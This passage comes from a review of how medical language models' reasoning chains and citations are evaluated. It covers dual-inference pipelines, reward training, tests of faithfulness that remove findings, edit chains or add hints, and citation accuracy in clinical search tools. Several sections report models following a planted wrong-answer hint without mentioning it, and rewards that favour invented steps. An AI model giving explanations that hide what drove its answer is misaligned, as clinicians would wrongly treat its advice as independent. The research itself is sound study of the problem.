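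The chains still helped indicate whether the answer was right. In a sample of 100, Savage and colleagues found false logic in 65% of the chains that led to wrong answers and 18% of those that led to right ones. If those rates hold at GPT-4's accuracy of 78%, an answer is wrong about half the time when its chain contains false logic and about one time in nine when it doesn't. A clinician would have to spot the false logic to benefit. Reviewers who know that an answer is wrong may also look harder for faults in the reasoning.

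A differential diagnosis matters least when most of the relevant findings are already available, as they are in exam vignettes. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Rao and colleagues that tested 21 models on 29 vignettes. According to Technology Networks, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but the models consistently did poorly at the earlier steps, including the differential. Prompting a model for a differential therefore exposes the part of the work that models do worst. This is useful because a clinician can then see what is missing, but it gives no reason to expect a better diagnosis.

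### Several passes over the same case

A prompt can only request an order of work. A program can enforce one by running the model several times and controlling what each run receives. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, use this approach to check diagnoses in both directions. Their system has four steps:

1. The model reads the patient's notes and proposes diagnoses, with the findings that support each.
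2. A second run receives only the diagnoses and lists the symptoms, examination findings and test results that usually go with them.
3. A third run compares the two lists with the notes. It removes mistaken reasons, adds findings that the first run overlooked, and marks any diagnosis with fewer than three supporting findings as doubtful.
4. The first run tries again with the doubtful diagnoses as feedback. The cycle repeats up to five times.

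Zhou and colleagues tested it on 560 short cases from textbooks and MedQA, for which physicians had written differential diagnoses and reasons. With GPT-4, its diagnostic accuracy was 0.533, compared with 0.472 for a method that generates five chains of thought and keeps the most consistent diagnoses. The accuracy of the reasons, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.334 to 0.446. In a manual check of 100 flawed outputs, factual errors fell from 17 to about 8, though 76 still left out at least two pieces of evidence. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, since five full cycles take about fifteen runs of the model.

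The second run draws on the same model's medical knowledge as the first, so an error in that knowledge, such as a symptom wrongly taken as typical of a disease, can appear in both runs and pass the comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent. The threshold of three findings is also crude, because a single decisive test result can justify a diagnosis better than four vague symptoms. The physicians gave 3.1 reasons per diagnosis on average, so many diagnoses that they considered reasonable must have had only one or two.

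*Teaching Large Language Models to Think Like Clinicians*, a researcher's account of a related method, describes one model taking three roles in turn. A preliminary step sorts the patient's notes into sections such as the main complaint, the history and the laboratory results. The model then proposes an interpretation as a junior doctor, revises it as a senior doctor, and writes the final explanation as the head doctor, the equivalent of an attending physician. The account reports better diagnoses and higher clinician ratings across several models and datasets, but gives no figures.

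In a hospital, this sequence makes care safer partly because the senior doctor has seen patients that the junior has not. Here the same network plays both roles, and the senior role starts from the junior's text, which may lead it to repeat the same mistake. The roles do leave a record of each revision, so a reader can see when a diagnosis changed. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for kidney cases, with three agents that follow the order of events in clinical practice. Kidney specialists scored nine separate reasoning steps, so they could identify poor early reasoning even when the final diagnosis was good.

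### Training on written reasons

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on examples, which can include reasons as well as answers. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5 models, which are small by current standards (77 million to 800 million parameters), on notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. Nurses on the line choose among twelve recommendations, from home care to going to the emergency department at once. In the first stage, the model learns to write a reason from the nurse's note. In the second, it learns to predict the recommendation and to write a reason for it. Training rewards text that matches the reference recommendation and the reference reason.

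When Reason2Decide handles a new patient, it predicts the recommendation first and then writes a reason for it, so the reason is a post-hoc justification. Learning to write reasons still improved the predictions, because it changed the network's weights. The middle-sized model scored 59.9 on macro-F1, an average over the twelve recommendations that counts rare ones as much as common ones. It scored 57.1 when trained on recommendations alone, and 58.3 when Hasan and colleagues skipped the first stage of training.

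Another language model, Qwen3 8B, wrote most of these reasons. For the full dataset, Hasan and colleagues gave it each note and recommendation and asked it to explain the choice. They used reasons written by nurses only in the second stage of an experiment with the smallest model and 12% of the data. Macro-F1 there was 50.8, compared with 48.8 for training on recommendations alone.

The nurse's reason and Qwen's can differ in substance. In one case the nurse recorded the guideline criterion that applied, which was constant mild to moderate pain for more than two hours. Qwen's version cited persistent abdominal pain, bowel changes and recent confusion. That reason may be medically sensible, but a model trained on such examples learns to give reasons that the nurse did not record.

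### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a medical reasoning model this way in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They turned exam questions into 40,000 open-ended problems, each with a single correct answer, and used half for fine-tuning and half for reinforcement learning.

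GPT-4o attempted each problem in the fine-tuning half, and a verifier (also GPT-4o) compared its answer with the correct one. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4o tried again using a randomly chosen strategy: taking a new approach, returning to an earlier step, checking its reasoning or making a correction. Once it succeeded, it rewrote the whole search as one fluent chain of reasoning, with transitions such as "hmm" and "wait". GPT-4o had changed course because the verifier rejected its answer, but the rewritten chains read like a doctor noticing a mistake and thinking again.

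During reinforcement learning, a correct final answer received a reward of 1, an incorrect one 0.1, and a response with no thinking before the answer 0. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 58.7% on MedQA before training, 69.0% after fine-tuning and 72.6% after reinforcement learning. The reasoning chains account for only part of this gain. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's final responses without the chains raised the score to 65.2%, and reinforcement learning then added 1.2 points instead of 3.6.

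ControlMed uses a similar reward but lets the user set the length of the reasoning chain. Lee and colleagues had a language model condense long chains into short, medium and long versions, then trained ControlMed to associate each version with a marker in the prompt. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a response earned 1 if it had the right format and a second model gave it a probability above 0.4 of matching the reference answer. Otherwise it earned 0. A response can therefore be rewarded even when its estimated probability of matching is below 0.5.

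On MedQA, ControlMed scored 71.3% with short chains, 71.2% with medium, 72.5% with long and 78.0% with no limit. Reinforcement learning contributed little to the 78.0%. The model had already reached 77.7% after its initial training on 1.4 million synthetic examples, dropped to 76.4% when it learned the length markers, and then recovered. A short chain saves reading time but doesn't summarize the long one. The model computes its answer from different text, so it may reach a different answer, as it did with the fracture question.

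Neither reward depends directly on whether the steps are true. Chen and colleagues write theirs as $r'(x, \hat{y}, y^*)$, where x is the question, ŷ the model's answer and y* the correct one, so the chain of thought is not an input. A further term keeps the model close to its starting point, but it doesn't measure truth either. Suppose one chain correctly notes an abnormal ECG and a raised troponin and concludes that the patient is having a heart attack, while another reaches the same conclusion from an invented family history. Both earn 1, so training treats the invented history as part of a successful response. A chain with only true steps but a wrong final answer earns 0.1.

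Training indirectly discourages false steps that lead to wrong answers, because those answers lose reward, so such steps should become rarer. It does not discourage false steps that do not harm the answer, and it favours any that happen to help. The usual tests would not reveal these steps either. *Critique of impure reason* notes, for example, that the published evaluation of HuatuoGPT-o1 covers only accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

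### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning chain instead of only the final answer. Developers can use the scores as rewards in training or to choose among several chains. Med-PRM is a medical version that checks each step against retrieved documents. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that such a model should catch. A chain includes an invented result for alpha-fetoprotein, a protein that some tumours release, relies on it in two later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. A reward based only on the final answer would give this chain full marks, while a good process reward model would give the step with the invented result a low score.

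To test step checkers, Zheng and colleagues took sound reasoning chains for 6,500 medical questions and had language models insert 14 kinds of errors, which physicians then reviewed. The released version of Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the faulty steps, but its combined score of 56.1% implies that it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. A model trained against it would often lose reward for correct steps. GPT-5.4, with only a prompt, caught 79.0% of the faulty steps and had a combined score of 75.4%.

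Zheng and colleagues also trained their own checker, based on Qwen3-8B and Med-PRM's training objective. It caught 75.7% of faulty steps and accepted 95.2% of correct ones, for a combined score of 86.6%. However, the errors used to train and test it came from the same procedure, and they may differ from the mistakes that models make unprompted. Physician disagreement also limits how precise the labels can be. Two physicians who independently marked the same steps as right or wrong agreed on 84.7% of them.

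Better step scores have so far produced only small gains in answer accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had three open models write 64 reasoning chains for each question in MedQA and another exam set. Weighting each chain's vote by the checker's scores for its steps raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Letting the checker pick the best chain was less accurate than the majority vote in five of six comparisons. Using the scores as training rewards might improve accuracy more, but this experiment did not test that.

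The checker's success varied widely by type of error. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 67.2% of false medical facts, 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. An altered number often contradicts something else in the text, whereas a false fact may contradict nothing, so detecting it requires medical knowledge. Omissions are also hard to catch, because the checker scores the steps that are present and has to infer a gap from what follows. Adding training examples with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 points, but slightly increased false alarms on sound chains. The equivalent gain for missing prerequisites was only 7 points. In a chest-pain case, a chain with such an omission might contain only true sentences and still recommend a clot-dissolving drug without first considering a tear in the aorta, which the drug could make fatal.

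## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer

A chain of thought can be entirely true and still have little influence on the answer. Researchers test its influence by changing the prompt or the reasoning and running the model again. They can delete a finding that the model cited from the patient's case, such as the troponin result in the chest-pain clinic. They can also edit the chain of thought, for example by deleting the sentence about troponin, and let the model finish from there. Or they can add a suggested answer to the prompt, such as a line saying that a consultant suspects acid reflux, and check whether the model follows it and reports doing so. None of these tests requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can run them on commercial models.

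### Removing a cited finding

For a question q, let A(q) be the model's answer and C the set of findings or concepts that it cites as reasons. The share of reasons whose removal changes the answer is

$$F(q) = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

where q∖c is the question with c deleted. If the assistant cites the ECG, the troponin and the patient's age, and only deleting the troponin changes its advice, the share is one third.

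*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasons and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. On average, the answer changed after 10% of removals for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini. The paper describes this as removing reasoning steps, but the researchers edited only the question.

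The researchers' own example shows how removing a stated reason from the case description can fail. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large vacuoles containing microbes, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The model's first reason cited the infections, so the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections". The next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so an unchanged answer can't show that the model ignored the infections.

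They also report that removing the cited phrases turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong (31% against 5% for ChatGPT), and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the 31% applies to far fewer answers. Of every hundred questions, ChatGPT had answered 92 correctly and 8 incorrectly, so the removals turned about 4.6 right answers wrong and about 2.5 wrong answers right. Average accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, 89% to 84% for Gemini and 86% to 78% for Claude, so the cited phrases did help overall. (The article's text gives Claude's fall as one point, but its table and its other rates fit eight.)

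*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied the formula to six models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B, on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong). The paper suggests that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

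Chance could produce much of this pattern. Bolla and colleagues also ran each unedited question ten times, at a setting that makes the output vary. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in 73% of runs on average, so a second run would differ from the first at least 27% of the time. Removing concepts changed its answers 28% of the time. If the removal runs used the same setting, rerunning the unedited questions would change at least 12% of answers across the six models, about half of the 23.3%. The study reports no unedited comparison that would show whether chance explains the changes. The effect of removing concepts is clearer for MedGemma, which repeated its answer in 96% of unedited runs but changed 23% of its answers after removals.

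The same doubt applies to the difference between correct and wrong answers. Models tend to give less consistent answers to questions they get wrong, so a rerun is more likely to change a wrong answer even if the input is unchanged. Easy questions may also contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one would have little effect.

Some of the removed concepts were never in the question. In one example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and her mother took lithium during pregnancy. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not. The researchers also count DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism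 as causal, although the question mentions neither, so the score is three out of five.

But the vignette never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, which the model inferred from the other findings. If the researchers left the text as it was, the changed answer was random variation. If they deleted the findings that suggest the syndrome, they tested those findings a second time. Hypoparathyroidism appears only as an answer option, "low PTH", and deleting the chosen option would force a different answer. Without these two concepts, the score is one out of three. The same model also changed its answer to this question after one of three paraphrases meant to preserve every clinical detail, so even the result for the heart defect may partly reflect wording.

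Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, and they warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the low overlap is weak support for it. Even when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, perhaps because it named the same finding in different words.

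### Editing the written chain

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's chain of thought and asked the model to answer again. For Claude Opus 4.6 on 486 MedQA questions, only 1.7% of deletions changed the answer. When the model received one sentence of its chain, it still gave its original answer 88.9% of the time.

Both tests left the full question in the prompt, so the model could solve it again. Its ability to answer from one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence mattered, since it might have done as well with none. Even after a sentence is deleted, later ones may still state the conclusion. In the example that opens the article, the third step notes a raised count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) and the eleventh names the diagnosis, so deleting the third step leaves the diagnosis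 in the text.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their written steps. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had such training, changed its answer after 74% to 88% of step deletions on five of six tasks, but after only 24% on the sixth, MedQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer after 65% of deletions on MedQA, but it answered only 42% of the questions correctly in this experiment, compared with 89% in Afolabi and colleagues' sample from the same dataset. Such a large gap suggests a problem with the setup, so the 65% is hard to trust.

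In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited reasoning chains from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They cut a chain short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant remark or swapped two neighbouring steps, then had the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score.

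Many of these edits were mild. The altered numbers moved by at most seven, so a 65-year-old patient would become 72 at most. A model given half a chain can also regenerate the missing half. More tellingly, asking for a chain did not help most of these models. Across nine open models, answering with a chain changed the score by a median of −0.4 points compared with answering directly. ControlMed, by contrast, gained 13.5 points on MedQA from its chain, so results from one model may not hold for another.

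Edited chains can also mislead in the other direction. Barez and colleagues point out that a chain with a missing or altered step may look unlike anything the model would write itself. The answer may then change because the text is strange, not because the step mattered.

### When two findings each suffice

Suppose either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis. If researchers delete either one alone, the answer stays the same because the other still supports it. The formula then counts both findings as unused and gives a score of zero out of two, although deleting both would change the answer. Shapley values handle this better by giving each finding half the credit, since a finding adds everything when the model gets it first and nothing when the model gets it second.

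This situation must be common in exam questions, because their writers include several clues to make one option clearly the best. The case of the boy with silver hair has at least three. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time gives a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons. Barez and colleagues describe a similar redundancy inside the network, where a model can reach the same answer by several internal routes, so if one fails another can take over. They count a step as causally irrelevant if removing it doesn't change the answer. That seems too strict, since a step can contribute to an answer even when something else would have replaced it.

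Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy mathematically. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most a fraction 1/k of them. The share N of removals that change the answer should therefore satisfy

$$N \leq \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \leq \frac{1}{N}$$

GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 0.1% of removals when it judged whether film reviews were positive. The inequality implies at most 1,000 routes to the answer, but the paper concludes that the model would need at least 1,000, which is absurd for so simple a task. Two routes are enough to reduce the rate of changed answers to zero, because the second still gives the answer when the first fails. The same holds for Claude's 1.7% on MedQA.

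Another of their experiments makes redundancy look more plausible. They wrote artificial film reviews and again deleted sentences from the models' reasoning chains. When the review had one clear cue, 3% of deletions changed Claude Opus's answer. When the cues conflicted, such as praise for the story and criticism of the acting, 35% did. So whether a model's reasoning steps seem necessary to its answer can depend on the evidence it is given. A patient with a raised troponin, a normal ECG and pain after meals resembles the conflicting reviews more than most exam cases do.

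Larger deletions also have larger effects. When Xu and colleagues deleted a whole sentence from the question, which can remove several clues at once, answers changed in 33% to 72% of cases. Most of their models were much smaller than those in Afolabi and colleagues' study, so the comparison is loose.

Better tests would delete findings in pairs as well as singly, and remove every mention of each. They would also rerun unedited cases to measure how often the answer changes by chance, and delete findings the model did not cite. If removing cited findings changes the answer no more often than removing uncited ones, a clinician can learn little from the model's list of reasons about what drove its answer.

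Replacing a finding is often more informative than deleting it. A clinician might see a case with a normal troponin instead of a raised one, but not a note with a blank in the middle of a sentence. Matton and colleagues took this approach in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which Bolla and colleagues consider the closest precedent for their own score. A second language model writes realistic versions of a case in which one concept differs, and a hierarchical Bayesian model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. The method depends on the second model changing only the intended concept.

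### What the new chain says about an edited case

When researchers edit a case, they can check the model's new chain as well as its new answer. Xu and colleagues changed a patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a word for severity, such as "acute" to "chronic", and then checked whether the new chain mentioned the change. The table covers 10,615 edits across eleven open models. It omits the three commercial models because the researchers stored only those models' answers.

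| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| New chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| New chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate and treat it as their main evidence that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. A simple word search produced these figures. When another language model judged whether each chain had used the edit, the rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

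However, an unchanged answer was usually the right response. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both judged the original answer still defensible or the case ambiguous. The 72.9% is therefore informative only because the chain also failed to mention the edit in those cases.

Failing to mention the changed fact can be harmless. If a question is about how a drug works, the chain need not mention that the patient is now 75 instead of 40. A model may also consider the new fact and decide that it makes no difference, without writing this down. A chain that describes the old case is more worrying for a clinician. In one example, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that mountain sickness is also known as acute mountain sickness, reasoned about that condition, and gave the same answer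 as before. The answer may still be defensible, but the chain misstates the question. The 72.9% includes both harmless omissions and errors of this kind, so it does not measure how often chains misstate the question.

In the 16.6% of cases where the edit changed the answer and the chain did not show why, the change usually had no good medical reason. The rate was 36% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) and 53% for Meditron 7B. The two clinicians also examined 75 changed answers. One judged 17% of them harmful, the other judged 33% harmful, and both judged 13% harmful. In one of these, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

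Most of the eleven models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two wrote chains of only about 21 words, which leaves little room to mention anything. Without those two, the rate falls from 72.9% to 68.5%. The researchers also told two models to derive their answers strictly from their written steps, but this made almost no difference to how the answers responded to edits. They note that a decorative chain is unfaithful only if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and that it may still help a reader check the answer.

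### Adding a hint

Hints avoid much of the trouble with redundancy. If a model switches to the suggested answer when a hint is added, the hint very probably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Afolabi and colleagues added to each of their 100 questions a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was right, the models chose that option 99% to 100% of the time. The table shows the results for wrong hints.

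| Model | Accuracy with no hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed wrong hint | Mentioned using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint in 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned the hint. It never mentioned a correct hint, so a reader could not have taken its silence as a sign that it had worked independently.

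The wording of the hint probably raised these figures. It stated the answer as a fact, and developers train these models to follow what a prompt tells them. The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, and the program that checked for acknowledgements searched only for set phrases, so it may have missed subtler ones. The result still matters for hospitals because a referral letter or an earlier note often contains a colleague's diagnosis. If a model adopts that diagnosis without acknowledging it, its answer can look like an independent second opinion.

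Less obvious cues had little effect on the same models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question where B was wrong. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. In an older experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a similar pattern cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36% but never appeared in the models' explanations. Newer models may be less susceptible, though Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 39%.

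In the final part of the study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. They also rated ChatGPT's replies as the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. Lay ratings of trustworthiness were much closer, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.91 for Claude. Laypeople found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand (4.20), although the physicians rated them the least complete (2.98).

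The raters agreed only moderately, and a limit on the length of Claude's output may have lowered its completeness scores. The ratings also concern short replies to patients, not the reasoning that the other experiments tested. They measure quality and plausibility rather than faithfulness, but they suggest that patients may trust a weaker reply about as much as a better one.

### Is a chain that omits the hint unfaithful?

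Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought needs further checks before it can count as an explanation of a model's decision. They set four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, not on a hidden factor. The chain must disclose every critical cause. It should also reason soundly, although they apply this condition loosely because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

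A chain of thought that omits a decisive hint fails the condition about disclosure, and usually the one about hidden factors too. In one cited experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Reasoning training seems to help somewhat, since in another experiment R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which lacks the same training.

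Careful readers can catch some failures without an experiment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and gets the right answer. The written steps could not have led to that answer. A physician might similarly notice that a model recorded a normal troponin and then recommended treatment for a heart attack because the troponin was raised. When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, the written reasoning contains no such contradiction.

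Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests mistake incomplete chains for unfaithful ones. A network computes along many paths at once, so any readable account must leave things out. They tested this mainly on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using general-knowledge and science questions. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and the highest figure was 60%. Those chains had affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

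They also tried sampling more chains for each question. If c of n sampled chains mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains made little difference.

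The figure of 0.9 is possible even if most chains omit the hint. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 chains would do so 89% of the time. A clinician normally reads one chain, which would leave out the professor 87% of the time. The result does show that the model can mention the hint, which supports the idea that it leaves things out selectively, but it doesn't make the chain the clinician reads any more complete.

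The third part of the reply concerns how a hint affects the answer. It can do so directly, or by changing what the model writes in its chain, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated these two effects using causal mediation analysis and found that chains could carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Suppose the line about the consultant leads the chest-pain assistant to focus on the patient's burning pain after meals and then conclude that the cause is reflux. The chain helped produce that conclusion, but the physician still does not learn that the assistant was following a colleague's guess, and may take its advice as independent support for that guess.

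The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue only that a chain's failure to mention a hint does not prove the chain unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness and that a faithful chain need not report every computation. But a hint that reverses a diagnosis is surely one of the critical causes of the answer, and omitting it is serious for a clinician whether we call the chain unfaithful or incomplete.

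Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that a model can solve hard problems only by writing out its intermediate steps, which would make those steps part of the computation. They accept that this may be true of some tasks and recommend testing each task separately.

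## Retrieved sources and citations

A clinician who doubts a step in a chain of thought can only compare it with what they already know. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with documents to write from, which the clinician can also open. In June 2026, 703,265 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant that works this way and cites its sources, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

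### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, a program divides guidelines, papers or a patient's record into short passages. It then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes this as the most common arrangement, though some systems search a graph of medical facts instead. In the chest-pain clinic, the rest would go as follows:

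1. The assistant turns the nurse's question into a search, such as "raised troponin, abnormal ECG, same-day cardiology review".
2. The program converts the search into a vector too, and ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it.
3. The model receives the question and the top few passages, and writes its answer.
4. The model or another program links statements in the answer to passages.

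A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the search vector q and the passage vector p:

$$s(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

A score near 1 means that the two texts are about much the same thing, but the passage may still be wrong, outdated or irrelevant to this patient.

The system then adds the retrieved passages z to the patient's case x in the model's input, so the probability of each new token becomes $P(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$. The passages can change the answer, but they don't restrict the model to their contents, because it can still use what it learned in training. The model often generates the citations too, writing a source number after a sentence because that number is a likely continuation. In other systems, a program looks for a matching passage after the model finishes the sentence.

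### What a citation leaves open

Suppose the assistant writes that patients with a raised troponin should see a cardiologist the same day, and cites a guideline. Even if the guideline exists, the physician doesn't know whether the cited passage supports the statement, applies to this patient, or influenced the answer.

The passage might not support the statement, because it recommends same-day review only when troponin rises between two tests. It might support the statement but exclude people with kidney failure, who often have a raised troponin without a heart attack. If this patient has kidney failure, the advice may be wrong even though the citation is accurate. Or the passage might support the statement and fit the patient, but the model would have written the same thing without it.

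Anyone with medical training can read a cited passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Judging whether it applies also requires knowledge of the patient. Reading can't show whether the passage influenced the model's answer. To test that, researchers would have to remove the passage and run the model again, and chance and redundancy would complicate the result, as they do when researchers remove a finding. For example, a model that learned a guideline in training may well give the same answer without the passage.

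Mesinovic and colleagues expect retrieval to make outputs "more faithful and verifiable". Links to passages make an answer easier to verify, but only experiments of this kind could show that the citations are faithful.

### Citation precision and coverage

Suppose the assistant's advice contains ten statements. Eight have citations, and a reviewer who opens them finds that the sources support six.

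| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision: how many cited statements have real support | 6/8 | 75% |
| Citation coverage: how many statements have a citation at all | 8/10 | 80% |
| Supported coverage: how many of all the statements have real support | 6/10 | 60% |

Of the other four statements, two have no source and two have the wrong one. They may still be true, but the physician has to check them some other way.

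Precision on its own is easy to inflate. If the assistant cited a source for only the safest of its ten statements, precision would be 1/1 and supported coverage 1/10. Whole answers also score much worse than single statements. If each of ten statements independently had a 90% chance of being supported, all ten would be supported 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

Researchers use these names differently. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of answers drawn from patient records, counts a claim without a usable citation as unsupported, so its "claim-level precision" for this example would be 6/10. A claim also needs evidence from the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent time, which would rule out citing last year's troponin as today's. *DeepTRACE* (2025), which audits general research assistants, counts links between statements and sources. In its worked example, four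 of seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7. The available sources could have provided ten accurate links, so "thoroughness" is 4/10. This thoroughness standard is harsh for clinical use, where one good source per statement is often enough.

None of these figures shows whether the answer left out something important. An assistant could support all ten statements and never mention the raised troponin. *CliniCARE-Bench* therefore separately measures evidence coverage, meaning whether the system found and reported the evidence the decision required.

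### How often sources support medical answers

SourceCheckup (2025) tested whether the sources that language models cite support the statements in their medical answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval.

Newer models rarely invent papers, but they still cite the wrong ones. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems with 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

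Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications. In 77%, the identifier was real but belonged to a different article. Some of these may be clerical slips that a reader could fix by searching for the title. But a correct identifier doesn't establish that the article supports the sentence, so the share of unsupported statements could be higher than these rates. An automated check caught 60 of 62 faulty references in a test set of 270, which suggests developers could remove most of these errors before a reader sees them.

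*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) assessed citations separately from correctness for a system that answers questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Half of the 96 sampled answers agreed with the expert consensus. Two reviewers could open each cited report with the passage highlighted and see documents the system had retrieved but not cited. This design can identify wrong answers with good citations and right answers with poor ones. However, the reviewers assessed different cases, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. They also saw the expert answer, which may have affected their judgement of the citations.

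### Evaluations of clinical search assistants

Most comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models measure answer quality or doctors' preferences, and the results conflict. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better. In a version with newer models, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical exam questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The exam gap may already have closed. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an OpenEvidence model called Darwin scored 100% on MedQA in September.

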